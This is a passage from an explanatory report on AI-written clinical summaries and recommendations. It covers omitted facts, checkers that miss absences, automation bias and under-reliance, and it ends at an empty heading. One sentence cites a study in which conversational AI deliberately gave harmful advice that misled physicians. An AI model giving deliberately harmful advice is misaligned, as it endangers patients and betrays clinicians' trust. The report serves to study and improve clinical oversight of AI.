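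Each step in summarising a record can lose facts, and older tools used more steps. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that drafted the narrative part of discharge summaries at the New York hospital group NYU Langone. The tool summarised each note longer than 500 characters and ignored shorter ones. It then merged these summaries into one for each day, described how each day differed from the one before, and wrote the final text mainly from those descriptions. A one-line note about a drug reaction would have been too short to include, and a fact in a longer note could be lost in any of four rounds of condensing. This process also frequently put events in the wrong order. Newer models can take in much more text at once and don't need this workaround.

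### Three kinds of omitted context

Summaries omit some facts because the software never receives them. Kahl and colleagues had ten physicians at UC San Diego test the summary tool built into Epic, a widely used records system. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (units of text, usually a little shorter than a word), and 27 of the physicians' comments concerned limits of this kind. One physician complained that a summary covered only two notes. Current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so length is now a less common reason for omissions. However, models still cannot summarise a phone call that nobody wrote down or a letter in another hospital's system.

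The software receives other facts but leaves them out of the summary. At UC San Diego, a summary left out that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes. Kahl and colleagues think the tool's single set of instructions caused some of these omissions, because emergency physicians and family doctors need different facts from the same record.

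A summary can also include a fact where the reader is unlikely to notice it, such as in a collapsed section or at the end of a long list of medicines. Software that compares the summary with its input will count this fact as present. It also can't detect facts missing from the input, so it finds only those that the summarising software received and left out.

### True sentences and a dangerous prescription

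Consider an invented patient who arrives at hospital with a fever and back pain from a kidney infection. The AI summary of her record includes these lines:

- She had a kidney infection in March, caused by the bacterium *E. coli*.
- Laboratory tests showed that ceftriaxone and ciprofloxacin would both work against it.
- She received ceftriaxone and then ciprofloxacin.
- Her fever settled within three days, and she went home on the fifth day.

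Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits a nurse's entry from March. Minutes after the first dose of ceftriaxone, the patient's throat swelled and her blood pressure collapsed, and the team gave her adrenaline and changed the antibiotic. From the summary, ceftriaxone seems to have worked last time, so the doctor orders it again. A doctor who had seen the nurse's entry would not give her ceftriaxone.

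The missing entry also changes the meaning of the third line. Hospitals often start with an injected antibiotic and switch to tablets as the patient improves, so a doctor would read "ceftriaxone and then ciprofloxacin" as a routine change. Checking the line against the medication chart will make the doctor trust the summary more, because the chart lists both drugs with the right dates.

Any of the three kinds of omitted context could cause this mistake. The software may have had no access to nursing notes, left the entry out, or put the reaction in a section the doctor didn't open. Prescribing software might still have raised an alert if the reaction had been on the patient's allergy list, but in this example nobody had added it.

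*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a companion study of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recordings of consultations. Of 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines.

### Counting what is missing

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written notes. The researchers produced the notes by running 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations through 18 versions of their software. Two doctors checked each note, first looking for support in the transcript for every sentence of the note, then looking for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. They called an error major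 if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found 3.8 omissions and 0.4 invented statements per note, a ratio of about nine to one. For major errors the ratio was lower, with 286 omissions and 84 invented statements. The doctors labelled 3.45% of sentences as omitted and 1.47% as invented, a smaller gap because omissions were measured against the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, many of which belong in no note, and inventions against the 12,999 sentences in the notes. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, which develops such software. Their totals include versions that performed badly, so these are not the error rates of a finished product.

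Later evaluations used real patients' records. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a ten-week pilot at Stanford, where software based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of hospital stays every night. Physicians used the drafts for 57% of discharges and gave feedback on 100 of them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* includes an audit of 50 AI drafts. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) cite an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of emergency visits. In their own test, they gave two clinicians AI summaries of 25 hospital stays and, for each stay, ten sentences from the record that their software had picked out as possible omissions.

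| Summaries | Number | Omissions | Invented statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock consultations | 450 | 3.8 per note | 0.4 per note |
| Emergency visits, GPT-4 | 100 | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| Patient records, UC San Diego | 147 | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| Hospital stays, Stanford pilot | 100 | In 25% of summaries | In 2% of summaries |
| Emergency discharge drafts | 50 | 6 | 1 |
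| Hospital stays, Lin and colleagues | 25 | In 24 summaries | Not counted |

Much of the variation probably comes from how thoroughly people looked for omissions. The Stanford pilot and Lin and colleagues' test both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet 25% of summaries had an omission in the pilot and 96% did in the test. Physicians in the pilot could report only the omissions they noticed while discharging patients, whereas Lin and colleagues' clinicians had a list of suspected omissions. The pilot's software also checked its drafts against the notes before sending them, which may have prevented some omissions.

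People also disagree about what a summary should contain. Of the 250 suspected omissions from Lin and colleagues' software, at least one of the two clinicians considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71. The researchers did not mix in sentences that had rightly been left out of the summary, so the test doesn't measure how readily the clinicians would have approved any sentence presented as a possible omission.

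The severity of the omissions matters more than their number. Stanford's physicians judged that 88 of the 100 drafts had no potential for harm. Many of the omissions concerned stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis. But those physicians had treated the patients and could compare each draft with what they remembered, which the family doctor who receives the finished summary can't do.

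### Comparison with human summaries

Doctors also omit information from their notes. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate of four omissions in the average human-written note, about as many as in the AI notes they studied, although the counting methods may differ. In the audit of emergency drafts, researchers checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the six items the drafts had omitted. The physicians had left out the item in 21 of 36 cases. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant, but the physicians could also have forgotten them.

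AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries receive similar ratings in direct comparisons. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* covers 292 pairs from a Dutch hospital. Reviewers rated most pairs as equal, the physicians' versions as slightly more complete, and the AI versions as more concise. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a comparison of 100 hospital stays in which the AI versions had more omissions and inaccuracies but the same overall ratings. The physicians' versions contained as many apparently invented statements as the AI's. Some of the physicians' statements may have been true, based on things they knew about their patients that nobody had written down. The AI summaries would have lacked this information because it was never in their input.

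An overall rating is a poor measure of a summary's safety, because a clear and accurate summary that leaves out one drug reaction could still score well. Judging AI summaries against human-written ones is also risky. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one important discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind.

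### Why readers miss omissions

A reader can check a summary for invented statements by looking for the source of each sentence, but to find omissions, the reader has to go through the record, decide which facts matter and see whether the summary covers them. In Lin and colleagues' data, the record of each hospital stay had about 580 sentences. If a reader needs 20 seconds to check a sentence and three seconds to read one, checking a 15-sentence summary takes five minutes and reading the whole record takes 29. A reader who has to do both saves no time by using the summary.

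Language models that check other models' work also have difficulty noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and asked eight versions of an AI checker to score them. The checkers gave the faulty note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not make the checkers usable.

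The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. That way, they checked for specific facts instead of searching for whatever might be missing. They still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version detected 25% of them and raised false alarms on 3% of the correct notes, and another detected 37% with 6% false alarms.

Having software list the facts before it writes a note does not necessarily help. When Asgari and colleagues had their model extract the facts from each transcript before drafting, it made 47 major omissions in 25 notes, compared with 24 omissions for a version that worked directly from the transcript.

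The evidence on human readers is less consistent. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to find important content that AI summaries had left out. The clinicians had the source text and about 11 minutes per review, and they found 50.4% of the omissions. The study used GPT-5 to determine what counted as an omission, so the clinicians may have noticed some of the omissions they didn't report but thought them unimportant.

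Fox and colleagues cite another study, in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. They may have been poor at catching both. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Epocrates adds that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. The replies were short, so the length of the text can't explain why the physicians left errors uncorrected.

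### How clinicians edit drafts

Small and colleagues studied editing under time pressure. Ten junior doctors at NYU Langone read a patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each of two summaries of the hospital stay, one written by AI and one by the patient's own physicians. Without knowing which was which, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

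Light editing could mean that a draft was good or that the editor checked it poorly, and both seem to have happened. Senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete, so there was probably less to add. But they also found more false or invented content in them. The edited physician version was better on this measure in 26% of the ratings, usually only slightly, and the edited AI version was better in 9.5%. The study can't show how many errors the junior doctors removed, because nobody rated the drafts before editing.

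In the emergency department study, the one invented statement described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. A physician who has just seen the patient can spot this error without opening the record.

Wording can mislead even a reader who finds the right passage in the source. One UC San Diego summary described a patient's severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, which could lead a doctor to delay surgery. Fox and colleagues found that clinicians' own notes sometimes recorded a doctor's tentative remark about a bruise as a definite diagnosis. These studies recorded changes in wording but did not measure their effect on treatment. To measure that effect, researchers would have to give doctors the same facts in different words and compare their decisions.

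Evaluations of AI summaries have focused more on time and workload than on risk to patients. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial whose outcomes include workload, time and satisfaction. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summaries analysed the risk to patients.

### Maintenance and inspection records

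These error rates all come from studies of medical text, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI summaries of engineering records, such as maintenance, inspection or incident reports, omit something. Summaries of engineering records can lose facts in the same three ways, and they can also lose a pattern that only appears across several reports.

Suppose inspectors measure a crack in a bridge at 8 mm one year, 11 mm the next and 16 mm the year after. The AI summary reports only that the latest measurement, 16 mm, is below the repair limit of 25 mm. This is true, and an engineer might reasonably schedule the next inspection in two years. But the crack grew by 3 mm in the first year and 5 mm in the second. Even if it keeps growing at only 5 mm a year, it will be 26 mm long when the inspectors return.

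A checker that looks for missing sentences would not catch this, because no inspector wrote a sentence about the trend. The software would have to keep all three measurements or calculate the growth itself.

### Source links

A source link connects a statement in the summary to the passage it came from. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add links for the facts in each AI draft. Readers who open the links can check for invented statements and changed wording much more quickly. The Stanford software also produces citations, and *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* has a button to show them.

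Links are much less useful for catching omissions. In the kidney infection example, all four lines could link to genuine entries that support them, and the doctor would still find the allergic reaction only if it happened to be near one of those entries.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which researchers at Duke University tested a tool with source links. Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed ten tasks based on patients' records, five with the tool and five with the records system alone. Tasks took about six minutes with the tool and nearly ten without it. Senior physicians who did not know which method a participant had used scored the finished work from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The trial's criterion was that each score should be at most half a point lower with the tool, and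 all three met it.

This is good evidence that a linked tool can save time without making the work much less complete on average. It doesn't show what the links contributed, because nobody used the tool without them. NYU Langone also plans a randomised trial, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, but it will compare clinicians who have the whole tool with clinicians who don't.

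### Flags for possible omissions

Some software searches the record for facts that an AI summary should have included. Lin and colleagues trained one such program on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes clinicians cover in their own summaries. For a new patient, the program takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, has a language model check whether the AI summary covers each one, and displays any that are missing. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents, but the program also learns clinicians' habits, including any tendency to leave out something important.

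Bedi and colleagues tested whether flags of this kind help. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. With flags, the clinician or the software pointed out 79.0% of omissions, up from 50.4% without them, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79.0% counts every correct flag, even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, an increase that could be due to chance, and they highlighted about half of what the software flagged. In an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags. The study therefore provides little evidence that the flags improved the finished summaries.

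Flags are also least practical for the longest records, where people most need a summary. Bedi and colleagues set their software to flag at least 85% of omissions on average. To do this for one set of hospital records, it had to flag 236 of the 359 sentences in the average record, so a doctor who read every flagged sentence would read most of the record.

### Search lists and missing-input notices

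Links and flags cannot recover a fact that the software never received. A search list shows which documents the software used, and a missing-input notice lists the ones it could not get. In the kidney infection example, "nursing notes not included" would give the doctor a reason to open them. But a search list could falsely reassure the doctor if the software had read the nursing notes and left out the reaction. The list would show the notes as searched, and the doctor might assume that they contained nothing important.

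Asgari and colleagues told their model to write "unknown" where the transcript lacked information. Together with other changes to the instructions, this reduced major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10, and minor ones from 114 to 74. We can't tell how much of the reduction came from "unknown" alone. They also measured only what the model wrote, not whether a doctor who sees such a note will look for the missing information.

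A summary's wording should also distinguish a confirmed negative from missing information. "No known allergies" should mean that somebody asked the patient. If the software found nothing about allergies, the summary should say "no allergy information found", and if the software couldn't access some of the notes, the summary should name them. A doctor can prescribe based on the first statement, but the other two are reasons to ask the patient.

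## Recommendations, and what experts do when they are wrong

Unlike a summary, which leaves the doctor to decide what the facts mean, a recommendation proposes a decision. A language model usually gives reasons too, so a doctor who asks about a patient with chest pain may get a list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and a suggested scan. The doctor can make a mistake by following this advice or by rejecting it.

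### How accurate the expert and the system are together

Three numbers determine how often an expert with access to advice makes the right decision. Let a be the share of cases in which the advice is right, r the share of those cases in which the expert ends up correct, and w the share in which the expert ends up correct although the advice is wrong. Then:

team accuracy = ar + (1 − a)w

Rejecting wrong advice isn't enough to count towards w, because the expert may replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

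Suppose a hypothetical expert is right in 80% of cases when working alone, and the system's advice is right in 90%. With the advice, the expert decides correctly in 95% of cases where it is right (r) and 40% of cases where it is wrong (w). Team accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%, which is much better than the expert alone and slightly worse than the system alone. If the advice is right in only 70% of cases, and r and w stay the same, team accuracy falls to 78.5% and the expert would do better without it. The advice improves the expert's accuracy only if it is right in more than about 73% of cases.

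The next table shows what this expert does to 1,000 recommendations, if r and w stay the same.

| Advice is right | Wrong advice the expert corrects | Right advice the expert spoils | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 93.9% |

The expert improves on the system only if they correct its errors more often than they replace its right answers with wrong ones. If the system is right 98% of the time and the expert corrects 40% of its errors, the expert must also be correct in more than 99% of the cases the system gets right.

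w can be low even when wrong advice did no harm, because a system often goes wrong on cases that are hard for everyone. Suppose the invented expert would get 60% of the cases the system gets wrong right when working alone. In 1,000 cases with 90% accurate advice, the wrong advice then leads to 20 fewer correct decisions and the right advice to 115 more. To measure the harm, researchers need to know how experts do on the same cases without advice, and many experiments don't test this.

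### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), required that the errors be ones a trained doctor could identify.

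Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received the errors. The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, both significant. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger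 among those who read the errors.

The training didn't fully protect these physicians. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether it did. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it compares wrong advice only with correct advice. Other researchers have compared wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which healthcare professionals did much better with correct AI advice than without any, and significantly worse with incorrect advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong judgement by 26%.

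Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that any wrong information misleads people. If so, the same errors in a colleague's letter might have lowered the scores just as much, and we can learn little about AI in particular from the trial. Bertović's inspection experiment supports their reply, because people also missed wrong sizes in a report they thought a human colleague had written. To settle the question, a trial would need another group that received the same errors from a person.

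The remedy depends on why doctors follow wrong AI advice, even though the harm to the patient is the same. Teaching doctors to be suspicious of AI should help if they trust computers too much. It would help less if they have trouble discarding any plausible suggestion, whether it comes from a person or a computer. AI errors also spread further than a colleague's, because a widely used model can give the same wrong answer in thousands of hospitals.

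### Overturned judgements and averaged estimates

Unlike Qazi and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues recorded what each participant decided before seeing the advice. In their experiment, 28 pathology experts looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. At least two weeks later, they did it again with estimates from an AI system. In each round they judged half of the images under time pressure.

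The percentage matters because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Rosbach and colleagues used a limit of 25% and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the limit as the true value. They recorded automation bias when an expert's own estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was wrong too.

Anchoring is a different effect. It means letting a number one has seen pull one's own estimate towards it, whether or not the result is an error. A common measure is the weight of advice:

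weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (advice − own first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted it completely. In each of these three invented cases, the expert gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

| True value | Expert alone | AI | Expert with AI | Result at the 25% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 30% | Correct judgement overturned |
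| 45% | 40% | 60% | 50% | Correct before and after |
| 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% | Wrong judgement corrected |

Only the top row counts as automation bias, although the expert treats the advice in the same way throughout.

The system was a working cell detector that the researchers trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest. It improved the experts' estimates overall, but automation bias occurred in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, within the 6% to 11% range that Rosbach and colleagues cite from other medical fields.

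That 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and automation bias was impossible. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the limit for a fifth of the images, for example, the experts would have given up a correct judgement in about a third of those cases. But people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, so some estimates would have crossed the limit even without the AI. A group that made both rounds of estimates unaided would have shown how many.

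In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own. They call this moderate anchoring, but it could also be sensible, because averaging two imperfect estimates often brings the result closer to the truth. They note that giving well-meant advice a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is independent of one's own estimate, and that people usually give it a weight of only about 30%.

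The effect of time pressure is more worrying. Experts under pressure didn't show automation bias more often, but they relied more on the AI, and when it misled them, their answers were further from the truth. A pathologist in a hurry has less chance to notice that an image is one the system handles badly.

### Outcomes that contradict the advice

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors correct a faulty system over time by watching what happens to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

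The labels did not affect recovery. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each group. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
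| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. That group would lose nearly seven recoveries as a result, and the "highly sensitive" group fewer than two. When the drug was useless, the physicians still thought it worked, and that it worked better in the patients the AI had picked out.

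The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by that percentage and overlooked how many patients recovered without it. In the experiment with the effective drug, they followed the label and left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little of the evidence that could have shown the label's faults.

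The physicians could still have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, a single physician would often see a gap of 14 points by chance alone. But such gaps would favour the "low sensitivity" patients as often as the "highly sensitive" ones, so they can't explain why the average rating was about 19 points higher for the "highly sensitive" group.

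Physicians who thought the AI was more reliable, or who had a better opinion of AI in general, did not follow the labels significantly more than other physicians. A hospital therefore can't assume that its sceptical doctors are the ones who check.

Vinas and colleagues also suggest a more charitable explanation, that physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Here they knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had been tested, so deferring to the label was a reasonable way to start. Their final ratings, given after seeing 60 results, are harder to defend. The task was also much simpler than medical practice, where doctors would know each patient's history.

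The source of the labels may not matter much. In the team's earlier experiments, members of the public behaved the same way when nobody described the classification as the work of an AI. This again supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

### What experience changes

Experienced doctors have more knowledge to check the advice against. Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, and saw a suggested rating for each one that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last two columns of the table give how accurate each group would be, according to the formula, if the advice were right 70% or 95% of the time.

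| Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Accuracy with 70% right | Accuracy with 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating despite wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but it still misled them more than half the time. Their overall advantage shrinks from about nine percentage points to less than four as the advice improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. All three experience groups gave the wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. The ratings are partly a matter of opinion, so some of these may be honest disagreements.

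Other studies support this. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years of practice, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training had a large protective effect among 20 radiology residents, but the group was too small to give a reliable figure, and the residents read descriptions instead of images. But Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found that AI that deliberately gives harmful advice can mislead most physicians, regardless of experience.

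Less experienced doctors also have more to gain from good advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, physicians chose treatments for stroke patients with and without a language model's support. With support, the share of correct decisions rose from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. Expert specialists' improvement was not statistically significant, probably because they were already doing well. If a hospital gives everyone the same tool, both the benefit and the risk may therefore be largest among junior staff.

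A well-argued recommendation can persuade experts whether it is right or wrong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest images with advice from language models. When the model argued better, the odds that readers rejected a correct suggestion fell by 21%, but the odds that they accepted a wrong one rose by 71%. In one case, the model mistook a growth on the lining of the lung for a different tumour and explained its choice well, and four of five readers agreed with it. In another, three of five readers were wrong until the model correctly identified a fungal infection, and then all five got it right.

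In the formula, a better argument raises r and lowers w, so it helps only if the model is right often enough. In Song and colleagues' two set-ups, GPT-5, working from a radiologist's written description of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right in 27%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the newer model and how much to the description. The more accurate set-up also depends on the radiologist it is meant to help. If the radiologist overlooks something, the description will leave it out, and the model will give advice without it.

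### Rejecting correct advice

People can also trust a system too little. Epocrates reports that 75% of studies of algorithmic advice found some aversion to it, and that experts were the most averse. Experts' knowledge helps them recognise bad recommendations, but it may also make them confident enough to reject good ones.

In one example from aviation, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had a system that detects an approaching collision and recommends a manoeuvre. The passenger crew received a recommendation to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. An air traffic controller, who could not see these recommendations, told the passenger crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, so both planes were descending when they collided.

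The automated advice was correct, and the crew had seconds to choose between it and the instruction of a controller with authority over them. International rules now require pilots to follow the system if it conflicts with the controller. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, so a pilot who departs from it can also defeat the other crew's manoeuvre. Such a rule suits a narrow task with very accurate advice and no time to check it, but medicine has few tasks like that.

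*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with GPT-4 and the usual references or with the references alone. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* gives the median scores as 76.3% with GPT-4 and 73.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored more than 92%.

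If these scores were shares of correct decisions, r could not have been higher than about 83%, even if the physicians had been wrong every time the model was. But the physicians did not see the answers that scored 92%. Those answers came from prompts that the researchers had written carefully. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and vague ones may have produced worse answers. The gap therefore includes both advice that physicians rejected and advice they never received.

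Training may close some of this gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work on patient care tasks, and suggests that the benefits may be larger for physicians trained in AI. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial who got only sound advice did score 84.9%, but that trial used different cases and a different model.

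Under-reliance is hard to spot in ordinary work, where nobody checks which advice was right. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of physicians who hadn't received one. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the physicians weren't copying the AI, but it could also mean that they hardly used its assessment.

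The Kenyan reviewers of AI Consult judged both the advice and the clinicians' responses to it. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, though most of the alerts were appropriate. Users may not notice when they follow bad advice or reject good advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students worked on a case with a chatbot. It improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26, and the students could not tell whether it had helped or hurt.

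### Comparisons with AI alone

Many studies could not have detected under-reliance, because they never tested the AI without a person. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis covering many kinds of work besides medicine, pools 1,955 comparisons of people with and without AI. Only 171 of these also include the AI's performance alone.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does as well as someone at the 70th percentile without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The researchers' previous meta-analysis, from 2024, covered mostly older kinds of AI and found differences of 0.64 and 0.23. The results vary so much between studies that these averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

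The 2024 results also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People who are better at a task are probably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. The finding for stronger people is more encouraging than the invented example, in which an expert lost accuracy by consulting a weaker system. Real experts may check weak systems more carefully than the expert in that example did.

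Clinical studies have a similar pattern. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI improves clinicians' performance. However, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of language models and also found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and very uncertain.

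AI has also beaten physicians in more recent comparisons. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on a series of cases, including the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The model named the correct diagnosis, or something very close, about 80% of the time, outperforming the clinicians. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a *Nature* study of an autonomous system called MIRA, which was right in 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

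Success still depends on the task. *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) scored models on clinical reasoning, with results from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Newer models generally did better, and all of these have since had successors.

In most of these comparisons, the AI also starts from a record or a written case, after somebody has talked to the patient, examined them and decided what to write down. A model that reasons better from that text may therefore have depended on a doctor's judgement about what to include. For the same reason, a clinic can't yet simply choose "AI alone", although AI alone remains the right benchmark for the step at which a doctor accepts or rejects a diagnosis.

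The experiments may also make teams look worse than they need to be. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and argues that the meta-analysis's pessimistic average comes from experiments that paid too little attention to how people learn. This is plausible, because someone using a system for the first time in a laboratory can't know its weak points. But the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw a result after every decision and learned little from it. Feedback probably has to be easier to interpret than a series of recoveries. It could, for instance, show directly how often the advice was right.

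analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that combining separate human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results because people and AI make different mistakes. When a doctor instead reads the AI's opinion before deciding, it can influence the doctor's judgment and make the two more likely to share a mistake.

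Almost all of this evidence concerns performance on a task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of them reported benefits for teams, but that researchers usually measured short-term task results rather than patient outcomes.

### When the advice gets better

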